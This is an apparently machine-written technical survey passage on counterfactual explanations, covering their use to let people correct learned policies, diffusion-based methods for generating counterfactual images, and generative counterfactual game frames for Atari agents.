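# Counterfactual explanations as a way for people to teach learned policies

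## What a counterfactual explanation is, and how a person could teach with one

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by showing a slightly different input that would have led to a different decision. In the standard example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns that the decision depended on income, but learns nothing about the inside of the model, which may contain millions of numbers.

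Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who might want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. People could also use these explanations to teach a model. Someone who sees that a decision depended on a certain detail may know that the detail should not have mattered, and could say so. If a program could then change the model to fit that answer, people who cannot write code or read a neural network could correct it.

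### Policies and the situations they meet

A policy is a trained function that takes what an agent observes and returns an action. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car or a program that plays a game. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as the position on a chessboard, and the actions are the moves available to it. Often the policy receives only an observation that captures part of the state, such as a camera image that doesn't show what is behind a cupboard door. Some policies return one fixed action for each state, and others return a probability for every possible action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes this distinction and most of the terms used here. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

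Many policies come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the total reward over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return from time t is r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + γ²r(t+3) + …, where the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1. Other policies come from imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and training fits the policy to the person's actions.

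Either way, the policy has learned from a limited set of situations and will be used in others. This difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a household robot that crashes when its owner sends it for a mug. The robot practised on ceramic and metal mugs at the factory, but the owner's mug is glass. They call this a state shift. In a reward shift, the user wants something other than what training rewarded. For example, the policy may have learned to fetch apples when the user would be happy with any fruit.

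### The nearest input with a different decision

Many counterfactual statements are true of any one decision. For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal one changes the input as little as possible. Let f be the model, a the original input, b the changed input, t the target output and d a measure of distance. The task is to find the b that minimizes d(a, b) subject to f(b) = t.

A toy example shows how much the counterfactual depends on d. Suppose a rule accepts a pair of numbers, x and y, whenever 2x + y is at least 4. The input (1, 1) scores 3, so the rule rejects it. By straight-line distance, the nearest accepted input is (1.4, 1.2). The shortest path to a straight border is at right angles to it, which here means moving two steps in x for every step in y. Changing only x gives (1.5, 1), and changing only y gives (1, 2).

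| Changed input | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes | Sum, with the change in y divided by 3 | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.2) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 2 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |

The closest counterfactual is different under each of the three distances. The last distance makes sense if y varies three times as much as x from case to case, because a change of 1 in y is then less significant than a change of 1 in x. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance of this kind, which divides each change by the feature's typical spread in the data and adds up the results.

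They show the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39.0 and a predicted result slightly above the mean. Under plain squared distance, the counterfactual that brought the prediction down to the mean had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Under the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.0. The network and the student are the same in both cases, but the two counterfactuals would give a reader quite different ideas of what the network relies on.

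Both answers are also incomplete. The toy rule uses both x and y, but (1.5, 1) leaves y unchanged, so someone who saw only that explanation might conclude that y plays no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference, because a counterfactual is evidence that the decision depends on the features it changes, but not that the other features are irrelevant. This limits the use of counterfactuals for finding a model's faults. As a remedy, Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals for the same decision.

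A counterfactual is not a general rule either. Raising x to 1.5 is enough when y is 1 but not when y is 0.5. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove more broadly that, for classifiers with finitely many features and values, no method can always return an explanation that consists only of new values and guarantees a changed decision whatever the other features are.

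### Validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility

Researchers mostly judge counterfactuals by four properties. Validity is the share of generated counterfactuals that change the model's decision to the target. Proximity is how small the change is in total, and sparsity is how few parts of the input it alters. Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles something that could occur in the domain.

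A search can return an invalid counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues' method minimises λ(f(b) − t)² + d(a, b), a penalty for missing the target plus the distance, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Take the toy rule's score as f, 4 as the target and squared straight-line distance as d. With λ = 1, the best b scores 3.83, and the rule still rejects it. With λ = 10, the best b scores 3.98. The method therefore keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to the target, and anyone who relies on such a search has to run the model again on the result to check that it is valid.

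Proximity and sparsity already conflict in the table, where the nearest point by straight-line distance changes both numbers. Plausibility conflicts with proximity more sharply. Suppose the accepted cases in the data cluster around (3, 2), with no cases between them and the border. Then (1.4, 1.2) resembles no real case, and a counterfactual at the centre of the cluster is five times as far from the original. *CountARFactuals* (2024) states that when all the well-populated regions lie far from the border, insisting on proximity gives unrealistic results. The conflict does not always arise, because it depends on where the model's border runs. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which changes the model itself to make its counterfactuals more plausible, reports that the average distance unexpectedly fell as well on most datasets.

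The worst case occurs with images, where changing many pixels, each too slightly for a person to notice, can flip a classifier's decision. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, is valid and extremely close, but it is useless as an explanation because the two images look the same to a person. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals could not reliably explain decisions about images until researchers could better characterise what real images are like. Later methods rely on generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in their training data.

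Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under a single protocol and found that none was best on every measure. Some of the methods whose counterfactuals stayed closest to the original input risked placing them in regions with little data. Two others combined near-perfect validity with good plausibility, but their counterfactuals were somewhat farther from the original. The methods that changed the fewest features were in neither of these groups.

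Good scores do not mean that people will rate an explanation highly, either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as clarity and plausibility, then compared the ratings with seven computed measures. Across all 85, only one measure correlated significantly with the combined rating, and not strongly (r = 0.31). It measures whether the changed input is closer to real cases of the target class than to those of any other class. The correlations for sparsity and proximity were below 0.1. Preferences also differed by topic. People preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but seemed to like obesity explanations that contained more. With 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could detect only large effects, so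 a modest link may exist, but it would not be strong enough for the measures to replace people's ratings.

### What the model would do and what the world would do

In the study of causation, "counterfactual" has another meaning that is easily confused with this one. It refers to what would have happened in a particular episode if someone had acted differently, such as whether a car would have hit a cyclist if it had braked a second earlier. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl for answering such questions: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, change the action, and predict the outcome through the same mechanism. Nobody can check the answer directly, because only one of the two courses of events took place.

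A counterfactual explanation is much easier to check because it is a claim about the model, and anyone with access can enter the changed input and see the decision. An explanation of the car's policy might show that the car would have braked if the cyclist had worn a brighter jacket, but not whether braking would have prevented the collision. Wachter and colleagues compare the model to a believer, S, and write that such statements "only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) nevertheless places counterfactual explanations on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causal questions. That seems defensible if the effect in question is the model's output, but misleading if a reader takes the explanation for a fact about the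 world.

Counterfactuals about an AI system's prediction can change what readers believe about causes in the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) told participants about Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and asked how strongly they would recommend various steps, from taking an advanced degree to buying an office plant. One group was told nothing about an AI system. A second learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. A third also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. In the first experiment, with 93 people, the third group recommended the steps more strongly than either of the others, although it rated them no better as predictors of salary than the second group did. The second experiment, with 271 people,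 found the same pattern, and adding a note that AI systems learn correlations lowered the recommendations to the level of people who had seen the prediction without counterfactuals. The effect in the first experiment was small, and a recommendation is only an indirect sign of a causal belief. Still, the result is a problem for teaching, because a person asked to judge whether a feature should matter may come to share the model's mistake just by reading the explanation.

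### From a changed input to a changed model

To teach with a counterfactual, a system and a person would have to get through six steps:

1. A program generates a changed input close to the original.
2. It runs the model on the changed input, to check that the decision really changes.
3. It shows the person both inputs, with both decisions.
4. The person works out what differs and understands that this difference changed the decision.
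5. The program asks whether the difference should have mattered. This question is the counterfactual query.
6. The program updates the model to fit the answer.

The four properties mainly concern the first two steps. A method can score well on all of them and still produce a picture in which the person notices the wrong thing. An explanation has to help at the fourth step, because people are poor at finding the cause of a failure unaided. If the robot hits the coffee table on its way to the glass mug, its owner may well blame the table. Peng and colleagues, who designed a framework that carries out the whole sequence, reason that seeing the same robot succeed in the same room with a ceramic mug points the owner to the material instead.

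The last step is harder than it looks because the owner's answer only partly determines the correction. If the owner answers that the material should not matter (it is task-irrelevant), the robot should behave the same way with both mugs, but the program needs another source, such as a demonstration, to learn what that behavior is. The correction should also apply to every glass mug, not only the one in the picture. If the owner answers that the material should matter (it is task-relevant), the program has even less information, because the answer leaves open how the robot should respond to the material.

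### What policies add to the difficulty

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and notes that counterfactual explanations remain under-represented in work on reinforcement learning. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute the gap to differences between policies and classifiers. One difference is that a classifier makes each decision independently, while an agent's action is usually part of a plan that extends over time. In their example, an agent in a grid moves right because it picked up a blue key earlier and is heading for the blue lock. Changing the present scene might make it go left without revealing that reason. The person may also have no opinion about a single action, just as passengers ask why a car took a certain route but rarely ask why it turned the wheel by two degrees.

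A policy trained by reinforcement learning also has no labelled training set. A classifier's training data show which inputs are plausible and include the right answers. Researchers can run a policy and collect the states it visits, but those states show only where this policy goes, faults included, and aren't labelled with what it should have done. Imitation learning has less of this problem because it starts from recorded demonstrations, though these cover only what the demonstrators happened to do.

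Gajcin and Dusparic add that a state may look almost identical to the original and still be unreachable from it. They show a chess position that differs little from the one on the board but can't be reached from it by legal moves, and they consider such a counterfactual useless to the player. That is right for advice on what to do next, but it seems too strict for teaching. The robot can't turn a glass mug into a ceramic one, but its owner can still say whether the difference should matter.

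The owner's answer, though, depends on what they want. Someone who thinks of the glass object as a mug will call the material irrelevant, while someone who asked for a mug and thinks of the object as a cup will say the material matters a great deal. Neither answer is a mistake, and the designers at the factory cannot know in advance which one an owner will give, so a program that updates the policy has to treat the answer as true for this user and this task.

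## How counterfactual images are made for classifiers

A program has to produce a visible change before a person can say whether that change should have mattered. Most of the work on this concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "smiling" or "zebra". Researchers have tried copying parts of other photographs and filling in gaps. Since 2022, they have mostly used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

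### Why the nearest counterfactual is invisible

The most direct method follows the classifier's gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the target class's score would rise if that value increased. A program can nudge every value in the direction that raises the score, run the classifier again and repeat until the label flips. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that such methods are prone to producing invisible adversarial perturbations.

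A toy calculation shows why. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 numbers, each a brightness from 0 to 255. Suppose the classifier's score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight equal to 0.001 or −0.001. Shifting every number by one level in the direction that raises the score would add about 197 to it, and nobody would notice the change. Repainting a mouth that covers 2,000 of the numbers, by 50 levels each, would add at most 100. The invisible change is also about five times closer to the original by straight-line distance (443 against 2,236). Real classifiers are more complicated, but many tiny changes can still affect the score more than one visible change.

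Some classifiers are also trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and following the gradient of such a robust classifier tends to produce visible, meaningful changes to the image. But Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that robust classifiers are less accurate than the best ordinary ones, so a method that works only for robust ones leaves out the models people most want to explain.

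Most later methods therefore rely on a generative model. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this uses one black box to explain another. Suppose a counterfactual turns a neutral face into a smiling one and adds wrinkles around the eyes. The classifier may use the wrinkles, or the generator may have added them because most smiling faces in its training data have them, and a viewer can't tell which from the picture.

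### Copied regions, filled gaps and latent spaces

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed a method that needs no generator. It takes a second photograph from the target class and searches for the fewest regions that change the first photograph's label when copied into it. For two species of bird, the region might be the head. A later section covers their experiment using these comparisons to teach people bird species. The copied regions come from a real photograph, but the combined image may not look like one. Kelly and colleagues object that the search accepts any swap that changes the label, even if the copied region wasn't the reason for the label in its original photograph, so it remains unclear why the swap worked.

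FIDO, which Chang and colleagues published the same year, looks for a small region whose removal changes the classifier's decision. Something has to replace the removed region, and a grey patch may itself affect the classifier, because few training photographs contain one. FIDO instead fills the gap with content that a generative model predicts from the surroundings, so the region it finds depends on what the generator produces. If the generator replaces a missing beak with another beak, the classifier's score will hardly change, even if the classifier relies on beaks.

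A third approach searches a latent space. An autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent code, and reconstructs the image from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn such codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The program changes the code instead of the pixels, using the classifier's gradient to choose the direction. The network that turns codes into images has learned to produce images like its training data, so it is unlikely to add invisible noise.

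But compression also discards details, and the changed image can lose them along with the feature in question. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) reran a latent-space method called DiVE on photographs of faces. It flipped the "smile" label in only 44.6% of cases. More search steps raised this to 92.0%, but then a face-recognition network matched only 73.4% of the changed faces to the original person, compared with a published figure of 97.3%. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) adds that a separately trained encoder can introduce its own bias if it does not fit the classifier under study.

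### Adding noise and removing it under guidance

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes a photograph x with random noise ε to give z = √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a series of steps. The network learns to reverse these steps. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

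To make a counterfactual, the program adds noise to the original image only up to a chosen step, which erases detail but keeps the layout, and then denoises it. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient moves the image toward the target class, while a penalty on distance keeps it close to the original. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

An ordinary classifier has never trained on noisy images, so its gradients on them are unreliable. DiME, a method that Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore finishes the denoising at every step and computes the classifier's gradient on the resulting clean image. It then rescales that gradient and applies it to the noisy image. If the label does not flip, DiME gives the classifier more weight and tries again. The procedure is slow because starting from step 60 requires 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830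 runs of the diffusion model, which agrees with the reported figure of about 1,800.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. It flipped the "smile" label in 97.6% of cases. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar overall statistics, was 3.17, against 29.4 for the best earlier method. In a smaller test of the guidance, DiME flipped 97.9% of the labels, while a version that took gradients directly from the noisy images flipped 19.7%. Adding and removing noise without guidance flipped 8.6%, so the generator can sometimes change a decision just by redrawing the face.

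A later variant, FastDiME, saves time by estimating the clean image in a single step. According to *FiRe* (2026), errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, also uses a one-step estimate, but they found that clean images were not enough. Guidance from an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, hardly changed the images. DVCE therefore adds a second, robust classifier. Let v be the direction of the ordinary classifier's gradient and w that of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows w. If it is larger, DVCE projects w onto a cone of 30° around v, which gives the direction of 0.87v + 0.5u, where u is the part of w at right angles to v, scaled to length 1. The chosen direction is always within 30° of v, so a small enough step along it still raises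 the ordinary classifier's score.

This guarantees that the ordinary classifier accepts each small step, but not that the visible features come from it. Its own gradient produced almost no visible change, so most of those features probably come from the robust classifier. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection, that the supporting model may obscure the target classifier's contribution.

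Augustin and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge images from three methods, this time explaining a robust classifier. They found meaningful changes in 62.0% of DVCE's images but considered only 34.7% realistic. For Blended Diffusion, an editing method that uses the same diffusion model, the figures were 38.7% and 52.2%. The more realistic images were therefore less informative about the target class, partly because people could call an image realistic whether or not it showed that class.

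ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) presented in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, turns the procedure around. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the image, but puts the diffusion model between the image and the classifier:

1. The program adds a little noise to the current image and removes it again, which washes out faint adversarial patterns.
2. It runs the classifier on the cleaned image and passes the gradient back through the denoising steps to the pixels.
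3. It changes the pixels and repeats this 50 times, with a penalty on distance from the original.
4. It marks the areas that changed most, restores the original everywhere else and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

In ACE, the diffusion model acts mainly as a filter. Only changes that survive its denoising can affect the label, so the attack on the classifier has to find larger, visible ones. ACE was 3.6 times faster than DiME, and its FID on CelebA smiles was 1.27 against DiME's 3.17 (lower is better). Jeanneret and colleagues warn that this FID comparison favors methods that leave most pixels unchanged, because the counterfactuals share those pixels with the originals. When they compared the counterfactuals with a separate set of photographs, the scores were much closer, at 3.97 for ACE and 4.89 for DiME.

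### Restricting where the image may change

A person who sees several changes at once cannot tell which one flipped the label. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) show a counterfactual that turns a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird. The bird's head and feathers change, but so do the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. They argue that such images invite confirmation bias, because viewers can pick out the change they expected.

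RCSB changes only the pixels inside a region chosen in advance. A program can choose the region by estimating how much each pixel contributed to the label, adding up these estimates within small squares, and keeping the squares with the highest totals. A second model can also outline a named object, or the user can draw the region by hand. An inpainting model, which has learned to complete images with missing parts, then redraws the region, guided by the classifier. In one example, changing only a cat's paws or only its snout made the classifier label it a tiger.

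This shows where the decisive change is, but not that the classifier normally relies on that region. Sobieski and colleagues also tried random regions covering 10% to 20% of the image. RCSB still flipped 87.6% of labels between zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), and about 97% in two tests with pairs of cat species or breeds. If editing almost any region can flip the label, a successful edit to the paws is weak evidence that paws are especially important.

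ECED, the method of Luu and colleagues, restricts the search to a region of the image and uses latent diffusion, which adds and removes noise in a compressed code instead of in the pixels. It chooses the region with a saliency map, a heat map of the areas that most support the current label, and discards the classifier's gradient everywhere else. The search then has to continue until the important region itself has changed, so ECED does not need a robust classifier.

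However, ECED uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with a prompt that describes the target class. For a cheetah target, the generator can therefore add typical cheetah features even if the classifier doesn't rely on them. Augustin and colleagues had chosen a diffusion model with no class information to prevent this. Luu and colleagues found that, on several counterfactuals, a saliency map for the new label highlighted the features that had changed. This suggests that the classifier responds to those features once they are present, but not that it led the generator to add them.

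*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the conflict between the classifier and the generator directly. The generator works in a latent space and at each step produces a direction toward a natural image, while the classifier's gradient gives a direction toward the target class. When the two directions conflict, CLEAR splits the gradient into a part that directly opposes the generator's direction and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the opposing part. It keeps 80% of the opposing part when the conflict is slight (a cosine of −0.1 between the two directions) and none when the cosine is −0.5 or below.

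Conflicts were frequent in all five tasks, and toward the end of generation they became more common but usually weaker. On smiles, keeping the whole opposing part flipped 99.7% of labels with an FID of 4.47. Removing all of it flipped 95.6%, with an FID of 3.66. CLEAR's compromise flipped 99.6%, with an FID of 2.18. So most faces do not need changes that run against the generator. The remaining 4% or so might need adversarial noise, or the classifier might depend on something that natural images rarely contain. These scores do not show which explanation is right, though the second would interest anyone looking for faults.

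Zeng and colleagues also compiled a table of results for several methods on pairs of ImageNet classes. It includes *MaskDiME* (2026), which uses the classifier's gradients to update the editable area as it runs, and two versions of ACE with different distance penalties.

| Method | Zebra and sorrel: labels flipped | Zebra and sorrel: FID | Persian and Egyptian cat: labels flipped | Persian and Egyptian cat: FID |
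|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% | 222.9 | 0% | 322.8 |
| FastDiME | 14.0% | 96.5 | 20.0% | 193.6 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | 98.5% | 46.6 |
| ACE (sparser changes) | 47.0% | 84.5 | 85.0% | 93.6 |
| ACE (broader changes) | 81.0% | 67.7 | 97.0% | 107.3 |
| RCSB | 94.7% | 8.0 | 100% | 23.0 |
| ECED | 98.5% | 63.1 | 100% | 44.3 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 32.5 | 100% | 36.2 |
| CLEAR | 99.9% | 24.3 | 100% | 26.7 |

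The newer methods clearly flip more labels, but small differences in the table mean little. Luu and colleagues report an FID of 124.9 for DVCE on zebras and sorrels, almost four times the figure here, though for a different classifier. DiME's zeros may partly reflect its settings. On a higher-resolution set of faces, its default settings flipped only 41% of labels, and Jeanneret and colleagues raised this to 97% by increasing the classifier's weight. RCSB's low FID partly reflects how little it edits, since the version in the table redraws only 10% of the image. When it redrew 30%, it flipped 99.7% of the zebras and sorrels, but its FID rose to 13.0.

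### What the generator adds or leaves out

The clearest evidence of a generator's bias comes from a method that edits named concepts. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) gave a diffusion model a layer that predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "young". When the user switches one, the model redraws the image to match, while a gradient-based mask keeps the rest close to the original. On CelebA smiles, the method (C-VCE) flipped 97.9% of labels, compared with 99.8% for a latent version of DVCE, but it changed pixels 31% less on average. It also avoided the glowing teeth that latent DVCE sometimes produced.

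Oueslati and colleagues then used both methods to try to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The latent DVCE flipped the label in 74.8% of cases, often by adding unconvincing facial hair, while C-VCE flipped it in 1.3%. The researchers consider the low rate a strength of C-VCE because it reflects the correlations in the data, but it is a serious limitation for someone checking a classifier. The latent DVCE's results show that the classifier will label a woman with a beard as bearded, and C-VCE almost never produces an image that would reveal this.

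The same bias can add changes as well as suppress them. When asked to make a face male, C-VCE kept long hair, which some men in CelebA have, but removed makeup. Oueslati and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier uses makeup to recognise women, even if it doesn't. Retraining the classifier on that judgment, as some methods in a later section do, might then try to correct a fault that the classifier doesn't have.

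Making the images realistic does not prevent this mistake. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates counterfactual medical images without using a classifier. The method compares images of patients with images of healthy people, separates the factors the groups share from those that differ, and swaps only the ones that differ. He and Gori present independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage. It is an advantage for studying a disease, but not for studying the classifier, because a person would need to see the classifier's biases to correct it.

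Two measures address this question more directly than FID, but neither settles it. Jeanneret and colleagues proposed correlation difference in 2022 to test whether counterfactuals reveal spurious correlations. It compares how often attributes occur together, such as lipstick and smiles, in the counterfactuals and in the labelled data, then adds up the discrepancies over all attributes. But the classifier may not share the data's correlations, so a generator that copied them perfectly would get a perfect score even if the classifier ignored lipstick. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the prediction of a second, retrained classifier. A high share makes it unlikely that the changes exploit noise specific to one set of weights. It doesn't rule out generator bias, since convincing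 zebra stripes should change any competent classifier's prediction. The measure also penalizes a counterfactual that exposes a fault specific to the first classifier.

Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a generator. Given a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, their program finds the most similar scan labelled as a tumour, along with a minimal set of pixels responsible for that label. It then shifts the values in a small patch of the healthy scan step by step toward those pixels' values until the label flips, enlarging the patch if necessary. They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and compared it with a GAN and a diffusion model.

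On the brain scans, the method flipped 85% of labels within a tight limit on visible difference, outperforming both generators within that limit. The GAN flipped most labels, but its images were far from the originals and very similar to one another, which suggests that it had learned one standard way of drawing disease. On the skin photographs, the generators succeeded more often once larger changes were allowed, sometimes by replacing the lesion. Kelly and colleagues' images need not look like real disease, and they have yet to test whether clinicians find them useful. A doctor could say that a faint patch should not change a scan's label from healthy to tumour, but might have no name for what the classifier had responded to.

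The best evidence that generated images can show what a classifier uses comes from a small experiment with ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed in its counterfactuals that faces changed from "young" to "old" often frowned, and that faces changed to "smiling" had high, red cheeks. They then tested both ideas on real photographs. When one person frowned, the classifier's label changed from young to old. The classifier also labelled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red makeup on the cheeks increased its confidence. No generator had altered these photographs, so the effects come from the classifier. The experiment shows that counterfactual images can lead people to a real fault, but not how often they do, because Jeanneret and colleagues illustrate each idea with a single person and don't report how many other ideas they tried.

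## Generating counterfactual states for game-playing policies

A policy that plays a video game from the screen works much like an image classifier that outputs actions instead of labels. A counterfactual state is an altered game frame on which the policy would take a different action. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They wanted people to be able to test an agent before relying on it. A person would watch a recording of the agent playing, pause at an important moment and see what would have made it act differently.

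Game frames are simpler than photographs, but small errors in them matter more, because a bullet that covers only a few pixels can decide the next move. A frame also has to obey the rules of the game, and copying regions from another frame or filling in gaps can easily break them. Training data are easy to collect, because a program can run the agent and record as many frames as it needs. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) recorded 25 million steps of play for an extended version of the method, described in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They made the agent act at random about one time in five so that it would reach more varied situations.

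### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

Olson and colleagues split the policy network, which takes the last four frames in greyscale, into two parts. The earlier layers, the feature extractor A, turn the frames s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s). The last layer, π, turns z into a probability for each action, π(z).

Olson and colleagues trained a generator to redraw the frame from z, then changed z until the policy preferred the target action. The generator redrew real frames accurately, but the frames it produced from changed values of z were unrealistic.

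The generator, G, takes two separate inputs, the list of action probabilities and a code of 16 numbers that an encoder, E, extracts from the frame. The code should describe everything except the action. If the program keeps the code and changes the probabilities, G should draw the same scene with the differences that go with another action.

This works only if the code leaves out information about the action. If the code contains enough to redraw the whole frame, G learns to ignore the probabilities, and changing them has no effect. A third network, the discriminator D, therefore learns to predict the probabilities from the code, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make D's predictions uncertain. Suppose an agent fires whenever an alien is directly above its ship. A code that reveals the alien's position lets D predict the shot, so the encoder has to drop that detail and G has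 to recover it from the probabilities. Raising the probability of another action should then move or remove the alien.

Training minimises the sum of four losses, each averaged over the recorded frames:

| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖² | The encoder and generator learn to redraw the frame |
| Discriminator | ‖D(E(s)) − π(z)‖² | The discriminator learns to recover the action probabilities from the code |
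| Adversarial | −λ·H(D(E(s))) | The encoder learns to hide the action from the discriminator |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | ‖D_w(E_w(z)) − z‖² + MMD | A second encoder and decoder learn to compress z into a space that is safer to search |

H is entropy, which is highest when the discriminator gives every action the same probability. The weight λ controls how much information the encoder has to hide. If λ is too low, G relies on the code and the changes are almost imperceptible. If it is too high, the code loses so much information that the frames are distorted. Olson and colleagues set λ to 20 in 2019 and to 50 for most agents in 2021, but raised it to 100 for one agent to make the changes easy to see. The size of the visible change therefore depends partly on a setting the researchers chose by eye, and not only on the policy.

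Training needed another correction to preserve small objects. Most of an Atari frame is background, and the many tiny errors there can add up to more than the error from omitting a bullet. Olson and colleagues made training ignore any pixel within two brightness levels (out of 255) of the right value, so that badly wrong pixels had more influence.

### Searching for a different action

Once G has learned to use the probabilities, Olson and colleagues look for a value of z that the policy might really have, and give G the probabilities that follow from it. Giving the target action a probability of 1 would be simpler, but the policy may never produce such a list, and G would then have to draw a frame for an input unlike anything in its training.

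The space of possible z values has "holes", regions that correspond to no real frame. The Wasserstein autoencoder compresses the 256 numbers into 128, and its maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) term, which measures how much two distributions differ, keeps the compressed codes close to a fixed, simple distribution. This leaves fewer holes. The compression seems to lose little of what the policy needs, since the agent's average score stayed the same when Olson and colleagues let it choose actions from compressed and restored values of z.

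The program then makes a counterfactual state for a target action a′ in four steps:

1. It computes z for the original frame and compresses it to E_w(A(s)).
2. Starting from there, it uses gradient descent to find the compressed code z_w that minimises ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)).
3. It restores the result to 256 numbers and computes the new action probabilities.
4. It gives G these probabilities along with the original 16-number code, and G draws the frame.

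The distance term in step 2 keeps the new code near the original, and the logarithm falls as the target action becomes more probable. Olson and colleagues want the nearest code at which the target is the most probable action. The sum of the two terms only approximates this. Unlike the formula of Wachter and colleagues, it has no weight that the program can raise until the decision changes.

The search may go well past the nearest counterfactual, or never reach one. Suppose there are two actions and the target action starts at a probability of 12%, so its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are −2. If the log-odds rise by 4 for each unit of distance, the two actions are equally likely at a distance of 0.5, but the sum the search minimizes is lowest at a distance of about 2, where the target has a probability of 99.7%. If the log-odds rise by only 1 per unit, the actions are equally likely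 at a distance of 2, but the search stops after 0.06, with the target still at 13%.

A more serious weakness is that the method never tests whether the policy would take the target action on the finished frame. The search changes the policy's internal representation, and G generates the frame from the result. Olson and colleagues also decided against using the policy's response to the frame as a measure of quality, pointing out that it can be high for frames that anyone would recognise as fake and for adversarial perturbations that nobody can see. That is a good reason not to rely on this measure alone, but a frame is not a counterfactual if the policy wouldn't take the target action on it, however convincing it looks.

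Olson and colleagues compared example images from ten variants of the design to find out which parts were necessary. Feeding G only the action probabilities gave extremely poor frames. Replacing the probabilities with the compressed code gave good frames that usually showed no change. Another variant kept the encoder and discriminator but replaced the search with setting the target action's probability by hand to just above that of the original action. Its frames were as good as those of the full method and showed a small but meaningful change. The Wasserstein autoencoder therefore doesn't seem necessary for good frames, but it is still worth including because probabilities set by hand may not resemble anything the policy would produce.

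### Two submarines and a missing Ms Pacman

Some of the resulting frames are easy to interpret. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of each cube it lands on. One counterfactual shows that the agent would have hopped up and to the left if the cube up and to the right had already changed colour. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots at enemies, the agent would have turned around and fired if an enemy had been added on the left.

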